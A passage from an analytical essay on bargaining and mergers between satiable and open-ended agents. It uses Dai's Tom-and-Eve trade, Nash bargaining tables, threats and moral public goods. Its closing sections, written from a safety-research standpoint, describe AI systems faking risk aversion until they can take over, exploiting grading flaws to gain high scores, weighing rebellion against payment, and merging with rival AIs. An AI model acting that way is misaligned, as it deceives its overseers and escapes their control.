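| Expected product | B's units grow, but its share shrinks | No | No, but it needs a zero point | Probably |
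| Product of expected utilities | B's units grow, but its share shrinks | Yes, but the agent may reverse its choices | No, but it needs a zero point | Perhaps, though it blocks many gambles |
| Guaranteed minimum | None beyond the minimum | Yes, if the minimum is on expected utility | No | Yes, unless it blocks valuable gambles |
| Lottery between goals | B has a fixed chance of controlling everything | No, as both prefer a division | No | Only if division is impossible |
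| Separate holdings | B controls only what it owns | Only through trade | No | Yes, if the division reflects its power |

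## What if the merger is agreed before the parties know how much there is to divide?

So far, B and L have known how many units there were when they made their deal. Agents that merge early may not know how much of the universe they can reach, or how much they could do with it. This uncertainty gives them something to trade, because each can give up resources in the circumstances where it values them least.

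### Tom and Eve

Wei Dai described a trade of this kind in a 2014 forum post. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best current guess is that it will allow only about 10¹²⁰ operations before life and deliberate computation become impossible. Dai imagines two people who, some years ago, thought it equally likely that the universe would allow 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3^^^3. The number 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes.

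Tom is a total utilitarian. He wants as much happiness as possible to exist, and he cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about her own near future. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

Eve gains because money is equally useful to her in either universe. She has equal chances of winning $1 million and losing $100,000, for an average gain of $450,000. Tom could lose ten times as many dollars as he could win, but dollars are worth far more to him in the large universe. He would spend them on slightly raising the chance that superhuman intelligence turns out well, and in the large universe a good outcome would contain incomparably more happiness.

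Dai then applies the same reasoning to one person with mixed values. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that someone unsure about morality should imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Dai points out that delegates like Tom would have traded away their votes in universes like ours for votes in much larger ones. Now that our universe looks small, delegates like Eve should control the parliament. The person should then stop caring about how much happiness the distant future could hold, but Dai noticed that he still cared about it.

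### One bargain or two

Suppose R is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000,000, and neither B nor L gets anything without a deal. If they wait until they know R and then use Nash bargaining, B gets about 9 units if R is 100 and about 999 if R is 1,000,000.

Both parties could do better than those two deals. Suppose L gives B one more unit in the small world in return for some of B's units in the large world. B's utility in the small world rises by about 0.009, and B would have to give up roughly 900 of its 999 units in the large world to lose as much. Both parties have a higher expected utility if B gives up anything between 1 and 900 units.

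Economists call preferences *ex ante* before the uncertainty is resolved and *ex post* afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) use this distinction to separate two versions of the Pareto principle. The two separate deals fail the ex ante version but satisfy the ex post version, because once the parties know R, neither can gain without the other losing.

If B and L instead strike a single Nash bargain before they know R, they maximise the product of their expected utilities over both worlds. B then gets all 100 units in the small world and about 708 in the large one. B's expected utility rises from about 0.950 to 0.994, and L's from about 499,546 to 499,646.

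The single bargain implies one weight, about 502,500, for both worlds, while the separate bargains imply weights of 101 and 1,000,001. At that single weight, B has first claim to 708 units in either world. The small world has fewer units than that, so L controls none of it, while in the large world L controls 99.93 percent.

A footnote to *Universes can specialize*, a 2026 post on trade between agents in different universes, lists several deals that look good to parties who don't yet know their situation. Relatively risk-averse parties can reduce the variation in how well they do, while parties who care about scale can accept more variation for a higher average. B does the first and L does the second. B's utility is now 0.990 or 0.999 instead of 0.900 or 0.999, and L gets either nothing or about 999,300 units.

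Tom and Eve's case differs slightly, because the size of the universe changes what their money can achieve rather than how much they have. In a model of this case, B and L share 1,000 units in either world, and each unit makes one paperclip in the first world and a million in the second. L's utility is the number of paperclips. Separate bargains give B about 31 units in each world. A single bargain gives B all 1,000 units in the first world and about 21 in the second, and again both expect to do better. As in Dai's story, the open-ended party gives up everything in the world where resources can do little for it.

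If the parties also disagree about which world is likely, the weights shift toward the party whose prediction fits the evidence better, as they did for Critch's cake-dividing robot. Suppose B thinks the small world is 90 percent likely and L thinks the same of the large one. A single bargain still gives B all 100 units in the small world, but it gives B only about 317 of the million units in the large one, because finding that many confirms L's prediction.

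### When L would rather wait

Agreeing on a single bargain before R is known doesn't always benefit both parties. Suppose R is equally likely to be a million or a trillion units. If the parties wait to learn R, B gets 999 units in the smaller world and 999,999 in the larger, an average of about 500,500. A single Nash bargain made beforehand gives B about 707,100 units in either world. L's expected utility falls by about 206,600 units, while B's rises by only 0.0005. B has little to gain from insurance because even the smaller world has enough to satisfy it. The prospect of a trillion units nevertheless raises the weight on B's goal in both worlds.

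Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) examines how much it matters whether a group chooses before or after uncertainty is resolved. One theorem uses a concavity condition, which roughly requires that choosing beforehand leaves nobody worse off. It shows that any rule that meets this condition, respects Pareto optimality and ignores irrelevant alternatives must be a weighted sum or an egalitarian rule. Nash's rule is neither, so it must sometimes give one party a reason to delay.

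The single bargains above assume that both parties get nothing if the early talks fail. If they could bargain later, the later deals would be their disagreement point. This makes a large difference when R is 100 or 1,000,000.

| When B and L bargain | Units to B (R = 100) | Units to B (R = 1,000,000) | B's expected utility | L's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After they learn R | 9 | 999 | 0.950 | 499,546 |
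| Before, with nothing if talks fail | 100 | 708 | 0.994 | 499,646 |
| Before, with a later bargain if talks fail | 99 | 99 | 0.990 | 499,951 |

In the last row, L still gives up nearly everything in the small world, but in return it receives 900 units in the large one. B accepts because bargaining later would leave it with only 9 units half the time. By construction, neither party does worse than it would by waiting, so L no longer has a reason to delay. When R is a million or a trillion, the same fallback of bargaining later reduces B's allocation from about 707,100 units to about 31,600.

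### Frozen weights

Parties who merge early may also fail to consider how large R could be. Suppose B and L bargain expecting R to be a million units, and build a successor with w fixed at 1,000,001. If R turns out to be a trillion, the successor still gives B 999 units, whereas a new Nash bargain would give B about a million.

B loses less than 0.001 in utility, so the mistake hardly matters to it where resources can be divided. Conflicts over indivisible things are more dangerous for B, because the successor will now give up at most a millionth of what it owns for B's sake. If dismantling B's planet would give L two millionths of the resources, the successor will dismantle it. With a weight of a trillion, it would have left the planet alone even if dismantling it gave L half of everything.

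B would therefore like to renegotiate, but may have nobody left to negotiate with. The successor uses its current weight to evaluate any change of weight. Giving B another 999,000 units would add about 999 to B's term in the sum and subtract 999,000 from L's, so it refuses. L's original self, if it still existed, would also have nothing to gain from renegotiating.

L would have a reason to renegotiate only if B could still withhold something, and a full merger takes away B's veto. Suppose instead that the parties have signed a treaty that B can cancel, leaving both with nothing. To get the better deal, B would accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000 that the talks collapse. L would accept a risk of only about 1 in a million to avoid granting that deal, because the 999,000 units at stake are a tiny part of its trillion. By Zeuthen's reasoning, L, which will accept less risk, gives way.

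But that veto can worsen both parties' prospects before they learn R. When R might be 100 or 1,000,000, both prefer the single bargain to two separate ones. If either could reopen it after learning R, L would do so if R were 100 and B would if R were 1,000,000, and they would be back to 9 and 999 units.

B could instead ask for the original bargain to cover very large worlds. Suppose the parties assign a 1 in 1,000 chance to R being a trillion and otherwise expect a million, and both get nothing without a deal. A single Nash bargain then gives B about 31,600 units in either world, 32 times what it would get if they were sure of a million. L accepts because nearly all of its expected utility comes from the world where R is a trillion.

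A more extreme example leads to a conclusion like Dai's. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that R is 10²⁴. The bargain then gives B all of the million units in the ordinary world and about a billion in the enormous one, so L agrees to a deal that will almost certainly leave it with nothing. As with the merged agent's gambles, a tiny chance of a huge prize decides the outcome, but this time B benefits.

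### Deals that nobody made

One commenter on Dai's post objected to delegates giving up power permanently. A parliament that can make deals could adopt a single goal and dissolve, but that goal should respond to whatever the person later discovers. The commenter therefore thought the delegates should make conditional deals, which specify where resources go depending on the facts.

Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional in this sense, and so is a fixed weight, since it determines a division for every possible R. An unconditional division, such as a fixed share, would serve B badly. A share that gave B 708 units out of a million would give it only 0.07 units out of a hundred, for a utility of about 0.07. Another commenter replied that both delegates may *want* the person to become less responsive in a small universe. Delegates like Eve always want delegates like Tom to have less power, and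 delegates like Tom will accept less in the small universe in return for more in the large one.

Another objection is that a parliament that makes one decision at a time misses trades between decisions that every theory would welcome. Settling everything at once would allow those trades, but it makes the method even harder to apply, and it is unclear what should happen when the person changes their mind about ethics. The commenter who raised this objection suggested that the delegates might bargain over plans with a branch for every way the person's confidence in each theory could change, weighted by probability, but admitted that this would be messy.

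It is also unclear whether anyone should honour a deal that was never made. As one commenter put it, "There are some deals you should make but can't." Dai's argument relies on an idea from updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation. He said he knew of no specific argument against applying the theory here, but that its conclusion seemed counterintuitive, the theory itself might be wrong, and nobody knew exactly what it implied for humans.

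Another objection was that one side might be unable to keep its promise. A person who found themselves in the large universe might be incapable of the sacrifices promised to their utilitarian side, because years of hardship would make them less productive. In that case the utilitarian side never had a valid deal and owes nothing in the small universe.

The same commenter doubted that the deals were needed. Suppose a philanthropist splits their money equally between short-term and long-term causes while unsure how large the universe is. If it proves large, they should shift money to long-term causes, which now do more good, and if it proves small, they should shift money to short-term causes. This reasoning is right for an agent that already has a fixed weight. In the paperclip example above, such an agent gives B everything in the world where units make few paperclips, without considering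 past deals. But the argument doesn't determine the weight, and the early bargain is one way to set it.

The outcome for B and L depends a lot on when they merge. If they build the successor before they know R, L makes the deal itself and the successor carries it out. If they instead first meet in a world that they both know contains 100 units, B can point out that before L knew R, it would have agreed to give B all of them. But L would have agreed only in exchange for extra units in a large world that doesn't exist. An updateless L might honour the deal anyway, if it believed that B would have done the same in the large world. An L that maximises its utility given what it now knows would offer B 9 units.

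Dai later softened his conclusion. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument "for various reasons", and looks instead for ways our decisions might affect larger universes. But in a forum thread started by richard_ngo (2019), *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, he still called the issue "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" and was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it.

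### One decision or all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a closely related problem, which they call small worlds versus grand worlds. Bargaining separately for each value of R is like using a small-world model, in which a person bargains over one decision and ignores the rest. Bargaining once before R is known is like using a grand-world model, in which the person bargains over many decisions at once.

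In one example, Jenny is split between two moral theories and has two choices to make. If she bargains over both choices together, she reaches a compromise that each theory values at +9. Bargaining over them separately leads her to toss coins instead, which is worth an average of 0 to each theory.

Bargaining over everything at once is impractical, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a good theory should give structurally the same answer under many smaller descriptions of a situation. They call this condition small-world consistency. Nash bargaining violates it, but maximising a weighted sum does not, provided the theories agree that the decisions are suitably separable. This is one of their main reasons for tentatively preferring the weighted sum.

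B and L could use Nash bargaining once to set a weight, and their successor could then maximise the weighted sum in every later decision, trading off their utilities at the same rate each time. But the weight would still depend on which worlds the parties included in the bargain and how likely they thought each one was, as the one-in-a-million chance of 10²⁴ units shows.

If the parties can't yet make binding deals about a future issue, they may put off the merger. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, model two players who divide one pie now and another later. When one player cares more about the first pie and the other cares more about the second, they may postpone any agreement until both pies are available. If they can make partial agreements, they always divide at least part of the first pie right away, but may leave the rest until the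 second is available. B and L might similarly merge some resources at once and keep the rest separate until they know how large their world is.

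## How much can be hoped from mergers between AI systems?

People who find value handshakes encouraging may hope that merging with satiable agents would make an expansionist agent moderate. This hope is mostly mistaken. They may instead hope that satiable parties, perhaps including humanity, would get nearly everything they want while taking very little from anyone else. That is more realistic, but it depends on several conditions.

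### Would a merger make L moderate?

Suppose B and L own 500,000 units each, and a third party owns 1,000,000. L could attack the third party, but it has only a 20 percent chance of winning and would lose everything if it failed. Attacking is worth 0.2 × 1,500,000 = 300,000 units to L, less than the 500,000 it already has, so L does not attack.

B and L then merge to avoid a war with each other that either could win. Their successor owns a million units, which gives it a better chance of beating the third party, say 70 percent. With w = 100, the successor attacks if its chance of winning is above 50 percent, the same threshold L would use if it owned the million units. With w = 1,000,001, the weight that Nash bargaining implies, the threshold is about 67 percent. At 70 percent, the successor attacks in either case. B would have attacked only if it were more than 99.9999 percent sure of winning.

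The third party would have been safer if B and L had never merged. It now faces an opponent with twice L's resources and has lost a possible ally in B, which also had reason to fear L. The merger doesn't reduce peaceful expansion either. Once B has its units, each further unit is worth as much to the successor as it was to L, so the successor will settle or buy whatever L would have.

The exception is a B whose goal includes the third party's safety. If B's utility would fall to 0 whenever anyone conquered the third party, a successor with w = 1,000,001 would not attack at 70 percent odds, but one with w = 100 still would.

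### The best case for satiable parties

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives an attractive example of the second hope. Most people in the example hold fairly common-sense moral views, on which a single well-run galaxy would achieve most of the possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, like Tom in Wei Dai's story. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get a future close to the best possible by their own standards. The second group gives up one of 20 billion available galaxies, a far smaller share than the 0.1 percent that B gets under Nash bargaining.

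The two groups don't have to merge to do this, since a treaty would be enough. A treaty may be easier to reach because some groups care more about resources in our own solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Distant galaxies are also a riskier holding, since they may already belong to aliens. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay on trade between people with different values, predicts that people with diminishing returns will avoid such risks and end up trading most of their resources to people with linear preferences. The people with diminishing returns would then own little, but could still be almost fully satisfied.

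In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth can weaken the motive for conflict, even when the parties have to divide the gains. If resources are fixed, getting 90 percent of them is much better than getting 50 percent. But if they are about to grow a thousandfold, either share would leave a party far better off than it is now, so the difference between the shares matters less, and a party that fights could end up with neither. Drexler uses a logarithmic utility function and mentions satiable desires as a further reason for optimism.

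How well this works depends on the parties' utility functions. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each, and the total is about to grow from 1 unit to 1,000. Each can settle for 500 units or try to grab 900, keeping only its original half unit if the attempt fails. The table shows the largest risk of failure that each kind of party would accept.

| Utility function | Largest acceptable risk |
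|---|---|
| Linear, like L's | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 7.8% |
| x/(x + 1), like B's | 0.13% |

Abundance makes B very reluctant to fight for a larger share, but it restrains L much less. Drexler's argument assumes a single decision about the whole expansion, and he notes that a series of small decisions would be different. He adds that abundance can help only so far when people want higher status than others, and he considers the desire for power over others a remaining problem.

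### Power and enforcement

B needs something to bargain with. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that compromises between competing groups are necessarily weighted by power, whether or not we think that is fair. He compares a small movement that expects to grow with a start-up whose founders should not sell too early. The same reasoning suggests that a party losing power should settle soon, as humans might have to if AI systems keep becoming more capable.

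A satiable party like B can wait longer than most before settling, since it can still get a deal worth 0.968 to it when its chance of winning a war is only 0.1 percent. But it has to settle before that chance reaches zero.

The other side also has to prefer a deal to a fight. Tomasik imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. It would rather have an even chance of all the matter in reach than be sure of half, because half the matter makes a brain only a quarter as valuable. Two such agents would fight. But B asks for so little that L would still settle with it even if L's utility were the square of its units. L would get 999,001 units for certain, which would be worth almost twice as much to it as an even chance of a million.

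The deal then has to last after L no longer needs B. If B and L remain separate, a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything would deter L from seizing B's 999 units. But if L can seize them without risk, it has no reason to leave B any.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Enforcing them over cosmic distances would be harder. Tomasik calculates that messages from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, a region about 110 million light-years across that includes our galaxy, would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre. The congress could send inspectors to check whether a distant galaxy's inhabitants were keeping their promises, but the inhabitants could destroy the inspectors. He suggests putting members of every faction in each galaxy so they can watch one another, or agreeing on everything before anyone leaves.

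A full merger avoids the need for inspectors, because serving B is part of the successor's goal. But every copy of the successor then has to keep its goals for billions of years while it learns and changes, which Tomasik thinks would be very difficult to ensure. Some drift would be tolerable, since B would still get 99 units and a utility of 0.99 if w fell from 1,000,001 to 10,000. If B's goal disappeared from the successor altogether, no separate agent would remain to object on B's behalf.

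The agreement also has to keep B's units out of gambles that risk everything, because L's goal largely determines whether the successor accepts such gambles.

### Goals that reach everywhere

The Milky Way division works because the first group doesn't mind what happens in other galaxies. Many moral views are less local. People who think slavery or torture is wrong usually think it is wrong everywhere, so a galaxy of their own would not satisfy them if these practices were common in the others.

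Suppose B wants its planet to flourish, but its utility halves if anyone anywhere uses a certain cruel manufacturing process. The process would raise L's output by 1 percent. When the merged agent has a million units and w = 1,000,001, it bans the process, because the ban reduces L's utility by about 10,000 and raises B's weighted utility by about 500,000. If the agent grows to a trillion units and w stays the same, the ban would reduce L's utility by about 10 billion, so the agent allows the process. B still has its 999 units, but only half of its former utility.

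Two goals that concern the same things can sometimes both be partly met. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future. If total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for both. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, beginning with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Lifelike robots could replace some of the others. Tomasik suggests that both sides might value this at about 60. That is about 10 more than fighting, but a far smaller gain than the two groups get by dividing the galaxies.

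### Threats

A party can also demand concessions by threatening to do something the other side hates. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

Satiable parties can be especially vulnerable to threats, because a limit on how much they can gain doesn't limit how much they can lose. Suppose B has 999 units, and someone threatens to turn B's planet into a place of torment, which B values at −10. B would rather surrender all 999 units than face more than about a 9 percent chance of this. Even a 1 percent chance reduces B's expected utility as much as cutting its allocation from 999 units to 8.

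Merging ends B and L's threats against each other, but outsiders can still threaten their successor. To save B's planet from torment, the successor would hand over about 1,080 units if w = 100, and all one million if w = 1,000,001. A large weight on B's goal protects B in other ways, but it makes the successor easier to extort. The loss would fall mostly on L, which gives L another reason to resist such a weight.

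Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of threats could make them more common. They also do not find it obvious that a legal system that reliably prevents threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

Their conclusions about trade depend heavily on threats. For each kind of moral view, they ask whether compromise would lead to a future that achieves most of the value possible on that view. Among other distinctions, they separate views that weigh good and bad things against each other before applying a ceiling from views that apply a separate limit to each. For example, a future might contain 999 units of good and 99 units of bad. On B's curve, subtracting first leaves 900 units, which are worth 0.999, while applying the curve separately gives 0.999 −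 0.99, or 0.009.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If threats can be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, good and bad counted together, bad not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and bad counted together, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Likely |
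| Unbounded above, bad not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely if the view is linear | Unlikely if the view is linear |
| Unbounded above, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely if the view is linear |

Preventing threats makes the most difference to bounded views, which trade could otherwise satisfy with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving these views the small fraction of resources they need, since this could nearly fulfil many of them at once. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls trade and compromise the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. But he guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

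### Which kind of goal do humans have?

These discussions often assume that humanity is in B's position. Most of what people buy for themselves does have steeply diminishing returns. But as people get richer, they spend more of each additional dollar on the things whose returns diminish most slowly, just as the merged agent gives its additional units to L.

On an optimistic version of this argument, very rich people will turn to altruism once they have everything they want for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that spending will shift towards people's slowest-diminishing preferences, but doubt that these will necessarily be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a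 year at a 5 percent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic, but it doesn't show whether their other preferences are linear.

Reflection might push people in the same direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers may be much more likely to adopt linear views that give the distant future as much weight as the present. They roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences. If all these altruists had linear preferences, about one person in ten in the whole population would have them.

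Even a faint linear preference can matter a great deal. Suppose a human's utility is

x/(x + 1) + 0.00001x,

which is B's curve with a tiny linear term added. The first unit adds 0.5 through the first term and 0.00001 through the second. If this person and L use Nash bargaining to divide 10,000 units, and both get nothing without a deal, the person gets about 104, hardly more than B would. But if they divide a million, the person gets about 450,000. The 999 units that would satisfy B almost completely would give this person only about 9 percent of the utility that all million would.

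Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about timing. If people with such preferences bargained today, they might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they are very rich, only their linear preferences remain, and those are much harder to satisfy. Bargaining early may also be a mistake for someone who doesn't yet know that they will come to want galaxies.

Other models of human preferences are more reassuring. Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely change how much they give. They behave as though they devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good. One explanation is that each person contains two sub-agents, one selfish and one not, that bargain over what the person does. Such a person wouldn't spend everything on one preference after becoming rich. We don't know which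 model would describe people a billion times richer than anyone alive today.

### When both parties are open-ended

If humans turn out to have linear goals, they are no longer in B's position and have less to gain from trading with other linear agents. Suppose two people own a galaxy each, and one wants pleasure while the other wants freedom. If they could design a society that was almost perfect by both standards, they could build it in both galaxies, and each would get nearly twice as much value as before. Two such people can at most double their value. A hundredfold gain would need a hundred owners and a design that was nearly ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that such a design would usually exist.

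People with similar goals may find it harder to trade than people with different ones. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a situation in which linear parties can gain much more. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person may care about it too little to pay for it alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all paid. In the essay's example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally, and each person's utility is

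√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on basic goods, y is what they spend on something only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, and g is the total that everyone spends on a good they all value.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
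| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on copies adds 0.025 to a person's utility, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds almost nothing. But if everyone agrees to match each other's contributions, each dollar a person contributes brings $10 billion to the shared good, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. Each person's utility then rises from 260 to 505.

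A merger could achieve this automatically. A successor that gave everyone equal weight would count each dollar spent on the shared good 10 billion times, once for each person who values it, and would make the choices in the last row. People would still be tempted to stay out, because someone who kept their own $10,000 while everyone else merged would have both the shared good and their own copies, for a utility of about 755.

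Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign, but finds them fragile. If everyone has to sign, one refusal stops the contract from taking effect. If 90 percent is enough, each person can hope that the others will contribute. People could also change their values in advance so that they no longer care about the shared good and nobody expects them to contribute. Forethought currently favours a government that can tax people, despite its drawbacks.

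This also works only if the parties share some goal. Ten billion humans might share one, but humans and a paperclip AI might not, and then they would again have to look for uses of resources that served both.

### Making AI systems satiable

Developers could train an AI system to be like B, as Forethought proposes for risk-averse AIs, so that humans could buy its cooperation. The $394 that was enough when α was 0.01 is a wage of about 10 cents a day. The AI would accept the deal only if it thought humans were more likely to pay than its rebellion was to succeed, so the deal could not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning.

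Some evidence suggests that AI systems can be trained to be risk-averse. Forethought cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on just 32 examples led it to make risk-averse choices between gambles. Forethought also reports that in initial experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), risk aversion that models learned at low stakes substantially but imperfectly carried over to astronomically high stakes. But no experiment can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world, and a model with ambitious goals might fake risk aversion until it had that chance. Researchers also deliberately trained these models to be risk-averse, so the results don't show whether ordinary models' preferences level off as quantities grow. Forethought recommends that AI companies start by measuring their models' current attitudes to risk.

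Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal by Alex Mallen, argues that if an AI system already has an unintended preference that developers can easily satisfy, refusing to do so gives it a needless reason to work against them. Mallen's central case is a system that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but wants high scores so badly that it does careless safety research and exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Giving it the scores might let it concentrate on the research. Mallen would do this only if the system isn't caught behaving dangerously, and if giving it the scores neither makes it much less useful nor risks giving it more ambitious goals.

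Satisfying a preference that takes few resources to satisfy would do less good if the same system also had an open-ended preference. The system would devote any further resources to the open-ended preference, as a merged agent does once it has given B its units.

A satiable AI could also merge with an open-ended one. Suppose the AI with α = 0.01 thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it, and an open-ended rival invites it to merge, promising a small allocation for its goal. If the AI thinks the rival is at most 50 percent likely to keep its promise, it will prefer an offer of $394 from the humans even to a promise of the whole universe. But if it thinks the rival is 60 percent likely to keep its promise, a promise of about $190 is enough to make it merge, however much the humans offer. The successor would then have both AIs' abilities and seek resources much as the rival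 did.
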